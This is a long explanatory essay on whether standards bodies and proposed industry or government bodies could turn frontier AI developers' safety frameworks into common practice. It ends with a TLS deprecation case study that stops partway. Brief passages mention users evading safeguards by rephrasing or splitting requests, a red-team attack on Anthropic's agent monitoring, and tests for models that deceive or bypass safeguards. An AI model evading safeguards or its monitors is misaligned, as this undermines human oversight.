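# Could consensus standards bodies carry frontier AI safety practices into adoption?

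## How standards are made, and which AI safety practices are at issue

A technical standard is a document that sets out a common way of doing something, such as how far apart to lay railway rails or how to encrypt a web page. Standards bodies, the organisations that write these documents through a defined procedure, have produced many thousands of them. They can rarely force anyone to comply, yet rival companies often follow the same standard. That record interests people who work on AI safety. The frontier developers, a handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, each test and protect their models largely by their own rules. A standards body might turn the better of those rules into ordinary practice across the industry. Whether it could depends partly on how standards are made and partly on the nature of AI safety practices.

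Governments also publish technical advice that can look much like a standard. According to *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a slide deck from the US measurement agency NIST, an agency can issue voluntary guidelines on its own, but a standard needs consensus and the approval of a recognised body. In the American system, government agencies join that process as one group of stakeholders among many.

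### Who writes standards, and what counts as agreement

"Consensus" has a narrower meaning in standards-setting than in ordinary speech. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) share a rulebook, whose current edition (ISO/IEC, 2026) defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. It does not require unanimity, but the process must also involve trying to take every view into account and reconcile the arguments. Most standards bodies would accept a similar definition, but they differ over who decides when an objection has been answered.

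At the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the protocols that run the internet, the chair of a working group decides whether the group has reached consensus. Anyone may join the work, and people take part as individuals. *A Mission Statement for the IETF* (Alvestrand, 2004) presents this as a matter of principle. The IETF does not vote, because it has no membership roll to determine who could vote. Its motto, from a 1992 talk by the engineer Dave Clark, is "rough consensus and running code". "Running code" means that experience with working software counts for more than a design on paper. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains "rough consensus". A good chair asks who cannot live with a proposal, and why. The group must seriously consider each technical objection but need not give way, and an objector who still thinks the group has made a technical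 error can appeal. Chairs sometimes ask each side to hum to gauge opinion in the room.

Resnick argues that a hundred people in favour and five against might not amount to rough consensus if the five have a valid point that nobody has answered, while five in favour and a hundred against might still amount to it. He also warns against two kinds of false agreement, in which objectors give up from exhaustion or pairs of objectors each agree to stay silent if the other does. He wrote partly because he thought the IETF had been drifting towards majority voting, so his account describes the IETF's ideals better than it describes what happens in every meeting.

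In ISO and IEC, one national body represents each country. It nominates experts to help write the drafts and casts the country's vote. A frontier developer therefore has no vote, although its staff may well be among the experts. While a draft is in committee, the committee's leaders judge whether consensus exists. They must try in good faith to resolve any sustained opposition, but ISO/IEC say such opposition is "not akin to a right to veto," so the leaders may record it and proceed.

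In Europe, CEN and CENELEC write standards at the European Commission's request, often to fill in the details of a law. A company that follows such a standard gains a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Roberts and Ziosi point out in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* that the EU's AI Act relies on this presumption and that many of the European AI standards derive from ISO/IEC texts.

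The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) mostly leaves drafting to committees it accredits, such as INCITS for information technology, and polices their procedure. ANSI (2025) defines consensus as substantial agreement among the parties with a direct and material interest, which means more than a simple majority but not necessarily everyone. One acceptable test is that most of the committee votes and at least two-thirds of those voting approve. ANSI also asks for a balance of interests. For safety standards, the historical criterion is that no single category, such as producers or users, holds more than a third of the seats, so a committee of thirty could include at most ten people from the companies whose products the standard covers. A committee can get approval for a different formula, and nobody tests for dominance by one group unless someone complains in writing. ANSI (2026)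 has kept these rules in force unchanged.

Industry consortia choose their own procedures. The Frontier Model Forum, which several frontier developers founded, publishes technical reports on safety practice, and the engineering consortium MLCommons publishes benchmarks. Roberts and Ziosi observe that such documents often work much like formal standards. They are usually quicker to produce, but the member companies may be the only ones with a say in their content.

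### From proposal to publication

Resnick's document on humming is a decent example of the IETF route. Resnick (2013) posted an early version, numbered 02, in March of that year for anyone to read and criticise. By the autumn the document had reached version 05, and the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which approves IETF documents, issued a *Last Call* (2013) inviting the whole community to comment by 4 November. Two versions later, the IESG's *Document Action* (2014) announced approval on 28 April, and publication followed in June, fifteen months after version 02. The document is "informational", so it lacks even the weak binding force of a standard, and it came from one author. A protocol standard normally begins in a working group, then goes through the same last call and approval.

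An ISO/IEC standard must pass more approval stages. In the table below, "participating members" are the countries that have signed up to take an active part in the committee.

| Stage | What happens | Time allowed | Test for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Countries vote on whether to start | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it | Two-thirds of participating members voting, and four or five countries offering experts |
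| Preparatory | Experts write a working draft | No fixed period | Consensus in the working group |
| Committee | Countries comment on the draft | 8 to 16 weeks a round | Consensus, as the chair judges it |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour; no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | All national bodies vote on the final text | 6 weeks | The same two conditions |
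| Publication | The central office corrects and issues the text | 6 weeks | None |

The double condition at the enquiry and approval stages is stricter than it looks. Suppose only participating members vote, and they split 21 to 9. Seventy per cent are in favour, which clears the two-thirds bar, but thirty per cent are against, and the draft fails. (Abstentions do not count, and neither does a vote against that comes without technical reasons.)

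The default voting and commenting periods add up to 38 weeks, but drafting and answering comments take most of the time. A project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months lapses automatically, though one extension of up to a year is possible. To save time, a committee may skip its own comment stage, and an enquiry draft that passes without technical changes can go straight to publication. A committee can also issue a lesser document, such as a Technical Specification for a subject still under development or a Publicly Available Specification for an urgent market need.

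### Publishing, promising, following, checking

Publishing a standard does not by itself change what companies do. Alvestrand describes an IETF standard as an account of how to do something if you want to do it, with no attempt to mandate or police its use. A company may then promise to follow the standard, but only actually following it counts as adoption. Finally, someone may check whether the company follows it, which is called conformity assessment. The checker can be the company itself or an outsider, such as the auditors who certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard for AI.

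Arguments about AI governance often conflate these steps, although the gaps between them are large. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, documents that set out which risks a developer tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. Four more companies joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025, so eight of the twenty companies had not yet published the framework they had promised.

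Less is known about whether companies do what their frameworks say. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, and notes that no standardised outside audits of the frameworks exist. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), discusses a revision of one developer's framework and concludes that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments the company would not follow in practice. Adoption of formal standards is also hard to track. Roberts and Ziosi report that no public dataset shows who has adopted which AI standard, which is one reason they relied on interviews.

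### Standards a firm needs and standards it can ignore

Interoperability standards, which products must follow to work together, need little outside enforcement because a company that ignores them hurts its own sales. A train built for one gauge cannot run on another, and a browser that cannot use Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts web traffic, cannot open most websites. Alvestrand names interoperability as the benefit of an IETF standard.

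Safety and quality standards mostly lack this property. Roberts and Ziosi, drawing on older work in political science, compare them to rules on pollution, where the harm falls on somebody other than the firm that causes it. A developer that doesn't test whether its chatbot can help with biological weapons can still sell the same chatbot, and its customers will notice no difference. Companies therefore usually adopt such standards only under regulatory, reputational or commercial pressure, whereas they adopt interoperability standards with little prompting. Advanced AI has seen little demand for interoperability standards in any case, because one company's model seldom has to work with another's.

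Their evidence for low adoption comes from fifty interviews with AI standards experts. The interviews centred on fairness in language models, which is quite different from catastrophic risk, and some of the interviewees help to write standards and have a stake in the answer. But the difference in incentives follows from who bears the cost, so it does not depend on the interviews.

The two kinds of standard overlap, which matters for any comparison with the internet. An outdated version of TLS can still connect a browser to a server, but it is easier to attack. Deprecation, a formal statement that people should stop using an old protocol or algorithm, is therefore a safety measure inside an interoperability standard. A gatekeeper, such as a browser maker, can enforce it by refusing old connections, which cuts off any website that fails to upgrade. AI safety rules may lack this kind of enforcement.

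### The practices in question

Six practices recur in the frameworks and in the laws that now refer to them. The first is dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could help someone do serious harm. According to METR, Anthropic tested how much access to its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model helped novices with tasks relevant to biological weapons, and how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen. The second is misuse safeguards, which are meant to stop people from accessing such capabilities. Developers typically train the model to refuse harmful requests, then add filters on what users type and what the model produces. Bengio and colleagues caution that users can sometimes get past these safeguards by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps.

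Eleven of the twelve frameworks cover protecting a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because someone who steals them can run the model without the developer's filters. At the Emirati company G42, for example, the measures for the third risk level include encryption and access controls that require more than one person's approval.

Incident reporting means recording cases where an AI system caused harm and passing them on. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI both contain requirements for it. An outside audit is done by people who do not work for the developer. In March 2026, for example, METR described how one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

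Rules for pausing are the most drastic of the six. G42's framework requires the company to restrict a model's release if it cannot reach the required level of protection against misuse, and to pause further development of the model's capabilities if it cannot reach the required level of security. METR found conditions for halting release in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight.

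### The same outline, different numbers

In outline, developers' safety frameworks already look close to a shared standard. Most cover chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and some form of autonomous AI behaviour. Most also rest on "if-then" commitments, under which the developer adds certain protections if a model reaches a certain capability. Bengio and colleagues found that the frameworks are less alike in their risk tiers, thresholds and test frequency, and those in force at the end of 2025 show these differences.

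| Developer | Risk tiers | When it tests again |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High, critical | For each frontier model it plans to release, and after significant changes |
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | AI Safety Levels 1 to 4 and above | After a fourfold rise in "effective compute", or six months of accumulated improvements |
| Meta | Moderate, high, critical | At a first checkpoint, then further if the results call for it |
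| Microsoft | Low, medium, high, critical | At least every six months, as well as during and after initial training |
| Naver | Low risk, risk identified, high risk | Every quarter, or sooner if performance rises sixfold |
| NVIDIA | Scores from 1 to 5 | METR found no schedule |

Companies attach different consequences to the same rating. Meta will not release a model rated "high," OpenAI must put safeguards in place before releasing one, and Microsoft requires further review and mitigation.

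Thresholds are even harder to compare, because developers measure danger against different baselines. OpenAI asks whether a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind asks about added harm compared with a world without generative AI. Meta asks whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Read literally, that test might exclude a model that only matched a dangerous rival already on the market. The same model, with the same test results, could therefore exceed one company's threshold but not another's. A few developers, including xAI and Magic, rely on benchmark scores, which are easier to check but may be a weaker measure of real danger. Few developers set explicit numerical limits on risk itself, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power.

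The developers also leave different margins for error. A test measures a model at one moment, and the model may improve before the next test, so some frameworks include a margin. Google DeepMind, for example, sets alert thresholds that are meant to trigger before a model reaches the dangerous level.

The texts also keep changing. On 24 February, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the version in the table, adding recommendations for the whole industry and a procedure for external review of the company's risk reports. By the end of April, Anthropic had revised it again, letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company's public mission, request these reviews and approve the reviewers.

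Legislation has so far left most of this variety in place. California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework, comply with it, and describe the thresholds it uses. Companies that sign the EU code must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, and must update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. Developers must therefore set thresholds, but they still choose the levels, so two companies can both comply with SB 53 while using quite different thresholds for biological weapons.

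## Three views of who can make safety practices normal

To turn a dozen company frameworks into one common practice, someone would have to write the common version, and rival companies would need a reason to follow it. Some advocates look to the formal standards bodies, some want the developers to run a new body of their own, and some want governments to set the rules first. They all use the word "standards", which hides much of their disagreement. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) noted broad agreement that standards mattered for frontier AI safety, but also considerable vagueness about what the word meant and which type of standard would work.

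### The case for the formal bodies

The argument for bodies such as ISO and IEC is older than any developer's safety framework. In *Standards for AI Governance*, Cihon (2019) feared that countries would compete for AI companies by keeping their rules loose, so he wanted a global response. He preferred existing standards bodies to a new treaty organisation because reformers tend to get further when they work with states and fit into existing structures.

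Standards bodies appeal partly because they give weight to expertise. They generally expect anyone who wants to change a draft to give a technical reason, so a researcher who joins a committee can shape the text itself. If she testifies to a legislature instead, she only gives advice, which may never reach the law. Committee work also lets her continue her research, which she could hardly do as an official at a regulator. Standards are still political, and Cihon did not claim otherwise. Sound technical reasoning can support several versions of the same standard, and each version will favour somebody.

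He also hoped that standards would build trust between laboratories, and between states. A developer that publicly commits to a specific standard reveals something about how it works without giving away its research. Modest agreements on definitions and measurements might then lead to firmer ones, much as the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer provided a framework for the Montreal Protocol, though the comparison is loose because states negotiated both of those as treaties. The governments of the United States and China had both named international AI standards as a priority by the time he wrote.

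None of this explains why a company would accept a standard that costs it money. Cihon calls such standards, including safety standards, "enforced" because they need outside pressure to work. He describes the companies' situation as a Prisoner's Dilemma. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two developers each decide whether to run a safety evaluation. Each evaluation costs the developer that runs it 3 units and prevents 4 units of harm, a benefit the two companies share equally.

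| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | +1 | −1 |
| Developer skips | +2 | 0 |

The entries show what the developer gains. A developer gains more by skipping testing whatever its rival does, so neither tests and both get 0, although both would get 1 if they both tested. A certificate can change this if it brings its holder some private benefit, such as a government contract. Once the certificate is worth more than 1 unit, a developer gains more by testing whatever its rival does. That incentive disappears if a developer can get the certificate without testing, so Cihon pairs the private benefit with enforcement, often through outside audits.

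In much of his report, he looks for substitutes for the certificate. Government purchasing is the most concrete. At the US Department of Defense, a manager can cite an international standard in a request for bids, copy it into the contract, and later judge the contractor against it, though managers have a lot of discretion over whether to do so. Large companies can hold their own suppliers to a standard in the same way. Following a standard may also lower a firm's insurance premiums or help protect it in a lawsuit.

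Trade law can push countries toward international standards, but its force over frontier AI is limited. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a member state that regulates a product must use the relevant international standard where one exists and is effective and appropriate. A new ISO standard could therefore expose older national laws to challenge. But the agreement does not oblige any country to regulate. It covers products and the processes tied to them, which leaves out basic research, and scholars disagree about whether it covers purely digital goods. Countries may also depart from a standard to deal with urgent problems of safety or national security, and a government worried about frontier AI would presumably invoke that exception. Disputes are also rare. For 2015, Cihon reports about 25,000 notices of national measures and only six disputes.

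Multinational companies might spread a standard faster than trade lawyers could. If one large market makes a standard compulsory, a company may follow it everywhere to avoid running two systems, then lobby for the same rule abroad so that its foreign competitors bear the same cost. After the United States restricted ozone-depleting chemicals, for example, DuPont pressed for a global agreement to ban them. This may be the strongest mechanism in the report for the handful of frontier developers, who all sell worldwide, but it requires a government to make a standard compulsory first.

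The best evidence that firms will pay for an enforced standard is ISO 14001, on environmental management. Certification is voluntary and can cost upwards of $100,000 per facility, yet in 2017 there were more than 360,000 certifications in 171 countries. Companies sought them largely for their reputation with regulators. A certificate shows that a company has a system for managing its environmental effects, but it doesn't show that those effects are small. Cihon says that ISO 14001 has not solved the larger environmental problems and that AI standards would not be a complete solution either.

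He is also clear that the approach gets weaker the further a practice is from an ordinary sale, because customers, insurers and purchasing officers push for it less. He thought a safety standard for basic research and development was unlikely to appear without a concerted effort by AI researchers, and he knew of no precedent for standards that govern fundamental research. Several practices in today's safety frameworks are far from any sale. For example, no buyer is asking a developer to test a model halfway through training, or to limit what its own staff may do with an unreleased one.

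### What the formal bodies are building

In 2019 the leading AI laboratories were, in Cihon's words, "conspicuously absent" from standards work, but they have since joined it. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists nearly a dozen efforts the company has taken part in, including the IETF, the Frontier Model Forum and SC 42, the joint ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI.

Cihon recommended SC 42 as the venue for long-term effort. Governments cite ISO standards in their regulations, but he found no regulation that required standards from the engineers' association IEEE, the AI community's other main option. At the time, the subcommittee had produced little on safety. Its trustworthiness group was drafting three technical reports, on the robustness of neural networks, bias, and trustworthiness in general. The subcommittee has since begun a series on testing AI systems, ISO/IEC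 42119, which includes a part on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Documents like these could make two companies' results comparable, which they often are not now, but would not by themselves settle which results show that a system is too dangerous.

A more direct attempt began in the United States in June 2026, when INCITS, the American committee for information technology standards, opened project 594202x, a "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI". ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited people from industry, government, universities and civil society to take part. The framework is meant to cover the whole risk management process for only the most advanced general-purpose systems, including new cyber and biological threats. In the announcement, Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model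 Forum, endorsed the project as a way to make risk management keep pace with the technology.

The Forum's support matters because its members already write technical reports on safety practice among themselves. INCITS would bring that material to a wider group, under ANSI's rules on balance and on answering objections. A statute or purchasing contract could also cite a finished standard by number. But a "framework" might set common thresholds and tests, or it might tell each developer to choose its own and write them down, which California's SB 53 already requires. The announcement set no completion date.

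A day after that announcement, the Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts many open-source software projects, launched the Appia Foundation, which focuses more on checking whether standards are met than on writing them. It will turn general standards into criteria that an assessor can apply. Its thirteen initial members include three large AI developers (Google, Microsoft and OpenAI), but not Anthropic or Meta. Other members include industrial firms such as Siemens, Ericsson and Mitsubishi Electric, and the payments company Mastercard.

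Appia plans two layers of specifications, "requirements and guidance" and "assessment enablement". They are to contain test criteria, evaluation guidelines and a classification of the components of an AI product. The specifications are meant to let companies pass evidence down the supply chain. For example, a bank might buy a customer-service assistant from a software firm that built it on a frontier developer's general-purpose model. Today the bank might have to investigate the whole product. Under Appia's scheme, the developer would show that the model met the modules that apply to models, the software firm would assess only what it had added, and the bank would receive both sets of evidence and examine its own use of the product.

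This gives a developer a commercial reason to be assessed, since one assessment could satisfy thousands of customers. It might also create the insurance incentive that Cihon described. Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs the member company Armilla AI, said shared criteria would let underwriters price AI risk.

The weak point is that evidence about a model may no longer hold after someone builds on it. A model that passes a test without web search may fail it when given a browser and a week of computing time. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty in its list of what an outside evaluation should disclose: the system tested, the tools and resources used, the methods of drawing out the system's abilities, and the checks on the results. A certificate without those details would be of little use to anyone building on the model.

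It is also unclear how much of Appia's work will concern catastrophic risk. Craig Shank, its executive director, spoke at the launch about AI decisions on loans, schools and jobs. OpenAI's Ann O'Leary spoke about translating frontier practices into open specifications. Most of the members sell or use ordinary AI products, so Appia may well work on decisions about loans and jobs first.

### The case for a faster body run by the developers

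On 14 July 2026 Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body that would test models itself. He argued in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that AI was advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it, and that testing had to be "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous" to keep up. He based the proposed body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate their own industry.

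The new body would choose benchmarks and set thresholds on them. A model that cleared the thresholds would count as "Frontier-class" and its maker as a "Frontier Lab". Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt. At first, Frontier Labs would voluntarily share each model for review up to 30 days before release. The body, working with federal agencies and the US national laboratories, would test for dangerous abilities in fields such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to bypass its safeguards. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market, and this could apply to foreign and open models too. If the dangers grew serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the labs. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*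 (2026) opens its account of the plan with this power.

The main argument for this approach is speed. Hassabis would revise the tests perhaps every quarter, retiring any that had become too easy. At that rate, the tests would go through twelve revisions in the 36 months allowed for an ISO/IEC project. The other argument is capacity. Testing a frontier model takes scarce specialists and a great deal of computing power, and Hassabis expects industry to provide most of the money for both. The developers would also help design the first tests, because they know their models best. But he recognizes that a company that knows the questions can train its model to answer them, so the body would eventually need to write its own secret tests. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

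FINRA is a private organisation, but federal law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. In Hassabis's original plan, the equivalents were an eventual bar on untested models and federal oversight. Nine days after he published it, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the industry and the administration might soon agree on a regulator of this type, and that its success would depend on its design.

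That agreement did not come. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch their body by the end of the year or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they had wanted federal oversight at first, but a draft White House order found too little support inside the administration. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (Li 李), a Chinese account of the same report, attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government went any further.

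Most of this comes from unnamed people familiar with the talks, but OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

The proposed body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. According to Li, it would support third-party testing before release and write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. It would also specify how developers should carry out their existing voluntary promises and run a system for accrediting outside auditors. The last two would fill gaps, because some of the promises are vague and few people are qualified to check them.

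In September, the working group still had much else to decide, including whether SAFA should test models itself or leave that to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that already tests some of them. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources for the job. SAFA would set the benchmarks used to decide which models need evaluating. The planners expected Meta and many open-source developers to fall outside the first round, at least until their models crossed the threshold. By then, the head of the Canadian company Cohere had accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

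The planners seem to have wanted the respect of both parties. Li's list of people under discussion for the top posts includes Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, was a possible scientific adviser. Nobody had yet approached some of the candidates.

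By early December 2026 no launch appears to have followed, though all three companies had meanwhile joined a White House accord on voluntary commitments.

The September plan is much weaker than the July one, in which Hassabis described a body that could eventually keep a model off the American market. Stan notes that nobody had set out SAFA's enforcement powers, and without government backing SAFA could do little to a company that chose not to join. The developers can fairly reply that they asked for federal oversight and did not get it, and that common tests and qualified auditors are worth having in the meantime. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was more critical, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up a new institution.

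### The case for public authority first

People who think only governments can bind rival developers object to who gets to decide under both of these plans. They argue that how much risk of a catastrophe a society should accept in exchange for better AI is a political question, which neither a technical committee nor a company has any special right to answer. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the UK House of Commons' cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, takes this position and holds that such decisions must rest with a government that answers to Parliament, informed by researchers and companies.

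Britain is a useful case because it has seriously tried the cooperative approach. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has an international reputation for testing models, and it depends on developers to give it access. The committee wants to protect that cooperation, but says cooperation cannot guarantee access to a new model before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and the company disagree about whether a model is safe. The last of these is the most telling, because voluntary testing works well and a legal power would add little while the two agree, but the company decides when they disagree.

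The committee then lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. A standards body could contribute a lot to closing five of them. It could describe what independent verification of a safety claim involves, what evidence a developer should have before release, how to contain a model during internal use, what belongs in an incident report, and which precautions should come before the release of a model's weights, which can't be undone. Four others need a statute almost by definition, because a standards body cannot compensate victims, protect whistleblowers from dismissal, or give officials a right of access to a model or the power to halt its deployment. The committee reserves the last gap, the lack of any definition of acceptable harm, for government.

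Its proposals include a legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm. Under such a duty, Parliament would not need to foresee each new danger, which is an advantage in a field that changes monthly. The duty would also give standards a clear use, since a developer accused of breaching it could cite compliance with a recognised standard as evidence of proper care. The EU's AI Act already follows roughly this order, with legal duties first and standards second.

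The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), another British parliamentary report, reached a similar conclusion, though it dealt mainly with discrimination, privacy and redress. It found that powerful developers have far too much freedom to pass legal liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems, although those businesses are often less able to spot or prevent risks. It called for responsibility to fall on whoever is best placed to prevent the harm, which would usually be the developer for the dangers that frontier frameworks cover.

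Doubts about self-regulation extend beyond legislators. Stan reports that Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and that former Meta executive Nick Clegg also criticised the idea of labs policing themselves. On 22 September, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight. After hearing from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, said in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026): "we cannot allow AI companies freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control."

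The American proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) gives government a larger part in the technical work. It says AI has "no common measuring stick" and proposes that federal agencies create one. NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly define hazard levels for AI, with required safeguards at each level, and publish them within six months. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and would follow the way the US government already grades nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Independent examiners would then work inside the companies, as federal supervisors do at large banks, and a company that hid a known risk would face penalties.

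The six-month target is shorter than the time ISO and IEC allow for voting and comments alone, so government need not always be slower. But it is only a target, and the agencies would need authority and staff before they could begin. In July 2026 industry leaders had asked for federal oversight and the White House had drafted an order, but nothing came of it. By September, The Straits Times reported, President Trump was calling warnings about AI risk "hoaxes".

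A harder problem is that companies based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law, as the Commons committee concedes. Parliament could set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but it could not easily control how a Californian company trains one, or recall weights that a Chinese company has published. So the committee has asked for evidence on a global convention on AI safety, which it hopes Britain can help secure during the country's G20 presidency in 2027.

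The committee's report does not bind the government, but ministers have moved closer to its position. Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, records that on 30 November the prime minister set out principles for AI safety, many of which Byrne thought the report had anticipated. The prime minister also read out part of a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that companies now use AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development.

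### Where the views part

These positions overlap more than their supporters' disputes suggest. Cihon wants governments to write standards into law. Hassabis wants his tests to become compulsory, and the Commons committee wants to keep Britain's existing voluntary testing. The three still disagree on five questions.

Supporters of INCITS 594202x have to assume that publishing a standard is at least part of the reason companies adopt it. But companies may instead change because of pressure from a customer, a regulator or an embarrassing failure, in which case the standard merely records the change. The spread of ISO 14001 cannot show which explanation is right, because the firms that paid for certificates also wanted to please their regulators. A better test would be a case in which a body published a clear instruction and the dates of any later change are known, and the retirement of old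 versions of TLS comes close.

Formal standards may also be too slow. If AI is now accelerating its own development, as the AI Security Institute suspects, a standard that takes three years to write may describe models that nobody uses any more. Tests that change every quarter avoid this problem but give companies and auditors little time to learn them. A formal body may be able to write the parts that change slowly, such as what a report must contain, and leave the tests to a faster body.

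Any group that writes these rules will need help from the companies it hopes to restrain, because they employ most of the people who understand the models. The strongest members could therefore shape the rules in their own favor. Formal bodies rely on balanced committees and a duty to answer objections to limit this influence. SAFA's founders would be among the first companies it assessed, and would probably pay for much of it. Companies can influence governments too. If Li's account is right, two chief executives did much to stop the White House order.

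The plans also disagree on who should check a developer's claims and how much access the checkers should have. Appia would let many customers use the evidence from one assessment, which they would mostly take on trust. SAFA would accredit independent auditors, and the American framework would station examiners inside the company while it works. Checkers with closer access are likely to find more, but the developer has to reveal more to them.

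Finally, the three views differ on what a developer would lose by refusing. Under Cihon's scheme, it might lose contracts, cheaper insurance and some of its reputation. That may be enough to persuade a firm that sells to cautious customers, but not one that expects to win the race outright. Hassabis would eventually bar the developer from the American market. The Commons committee wants officials to be able to stop a deployment regardless of what the company stands to gain from it.

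## Whether the standard caused the retirement of TLS 1.0 and 1.1

TLS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website. The IETF published TLS 1.0 in 1999, 1.1 in 2006, 1.2 in 2008 and 1.3 in 2018. It formally deprecated the two oldest versions in March 2021, but the major browsers had started blocking them the summer before. That order of events counts against the idea that a standards body can change what companies do by publishing an instruction. But the IETF had also written the newer versions that replaced them, and it had been circulating drafts of the deprecation since 2018, so it may have influenced companies well before the formal deprecation.

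### How a browser and a server agree on a version

A connection begins with a handshake. In versions up to 1.2, the browser sends the highest version it supports, and the server chooses the highest version it supports that is no newer. If a browser that supports 1.2 connects to a server from 2005, the connection uses 1.0 and the page loads as usual. *On the Feasibility of Fine-Grained TLS Security Configurations in Web Browsers*, a 2018 paper, points out that the user of an up-to-date browser may therefore have a weak connection without knowing it.

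This flexibility means that an attacker who controls the network, in a café for instance, can tamper with the handshake so that two modern programs settle on an old version. To prevent this, both sides check a fingerprint of the messages they have exchanged. In TLS 1.0 and 1.1, the fingerprint depends on SHA-1, a weak algorithm. Moriarty and Farrell (2021), in *Deprecating TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1*, better known as RFC 8996, estimate that an attacker could defeat the check with 2^77 operations, which is an enormous amount of computing but well below the security margin that cryptographers now want.

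A server can also be at risk just by leaving an old version switched on. SSL Labs' *SSL Pulse*, a dashboard that tracks the security of popular sites, describes an attack called DROWN that exploits a server's support for SSL 2.0, a predecessor of TLS, to compromise its modern connections. A server with SSL 2.0 switched off is still exposed if it shares a key with one that supports it.

Browser makers are much better placed than server operators to retire TLS 1.0 and 1.1. *Towards Forward Secure Internet Traffic* (2019) observes that a few companies control the browsers, while millions of separate organisations run servers.

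### The slow start of TLS 1.2

TLS 1.2 fixed several known weaknesses when the IETF published it in 2008, but hardly anyone used it for about five years. According to *Browsers on track to block 850,000 TLS 1.0 sites*, by the web survey company Netcraft, many people thought TLS 1.0 was good enough. Firefox, the last major browser to add 1.2, did so only in 2014. Some server operating systems, such as Windows Server 2003, never supported it. Adopting 1.2 early also brought little benefit, since a browser that supported it still had to use 1.0 with most servers.

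In 2011 researchers demonstrated BEAST, an attack that could steal the cookies that keep a user logged in to a site. TLS 1.0 encrypts each new message using a starting value that ought to be unpredictable, but an eavesdropper can read that value off the previous message and use it to test guesses about the user's secrets. TLS 1.1 had fixed this flaw five years earlier. BEAST was therefore a good reason to upgrade, but browser makers added defences that made 1.0 safe enough to keep using. Because of these defences, SSL Labs no longer considers BEAST a threat.

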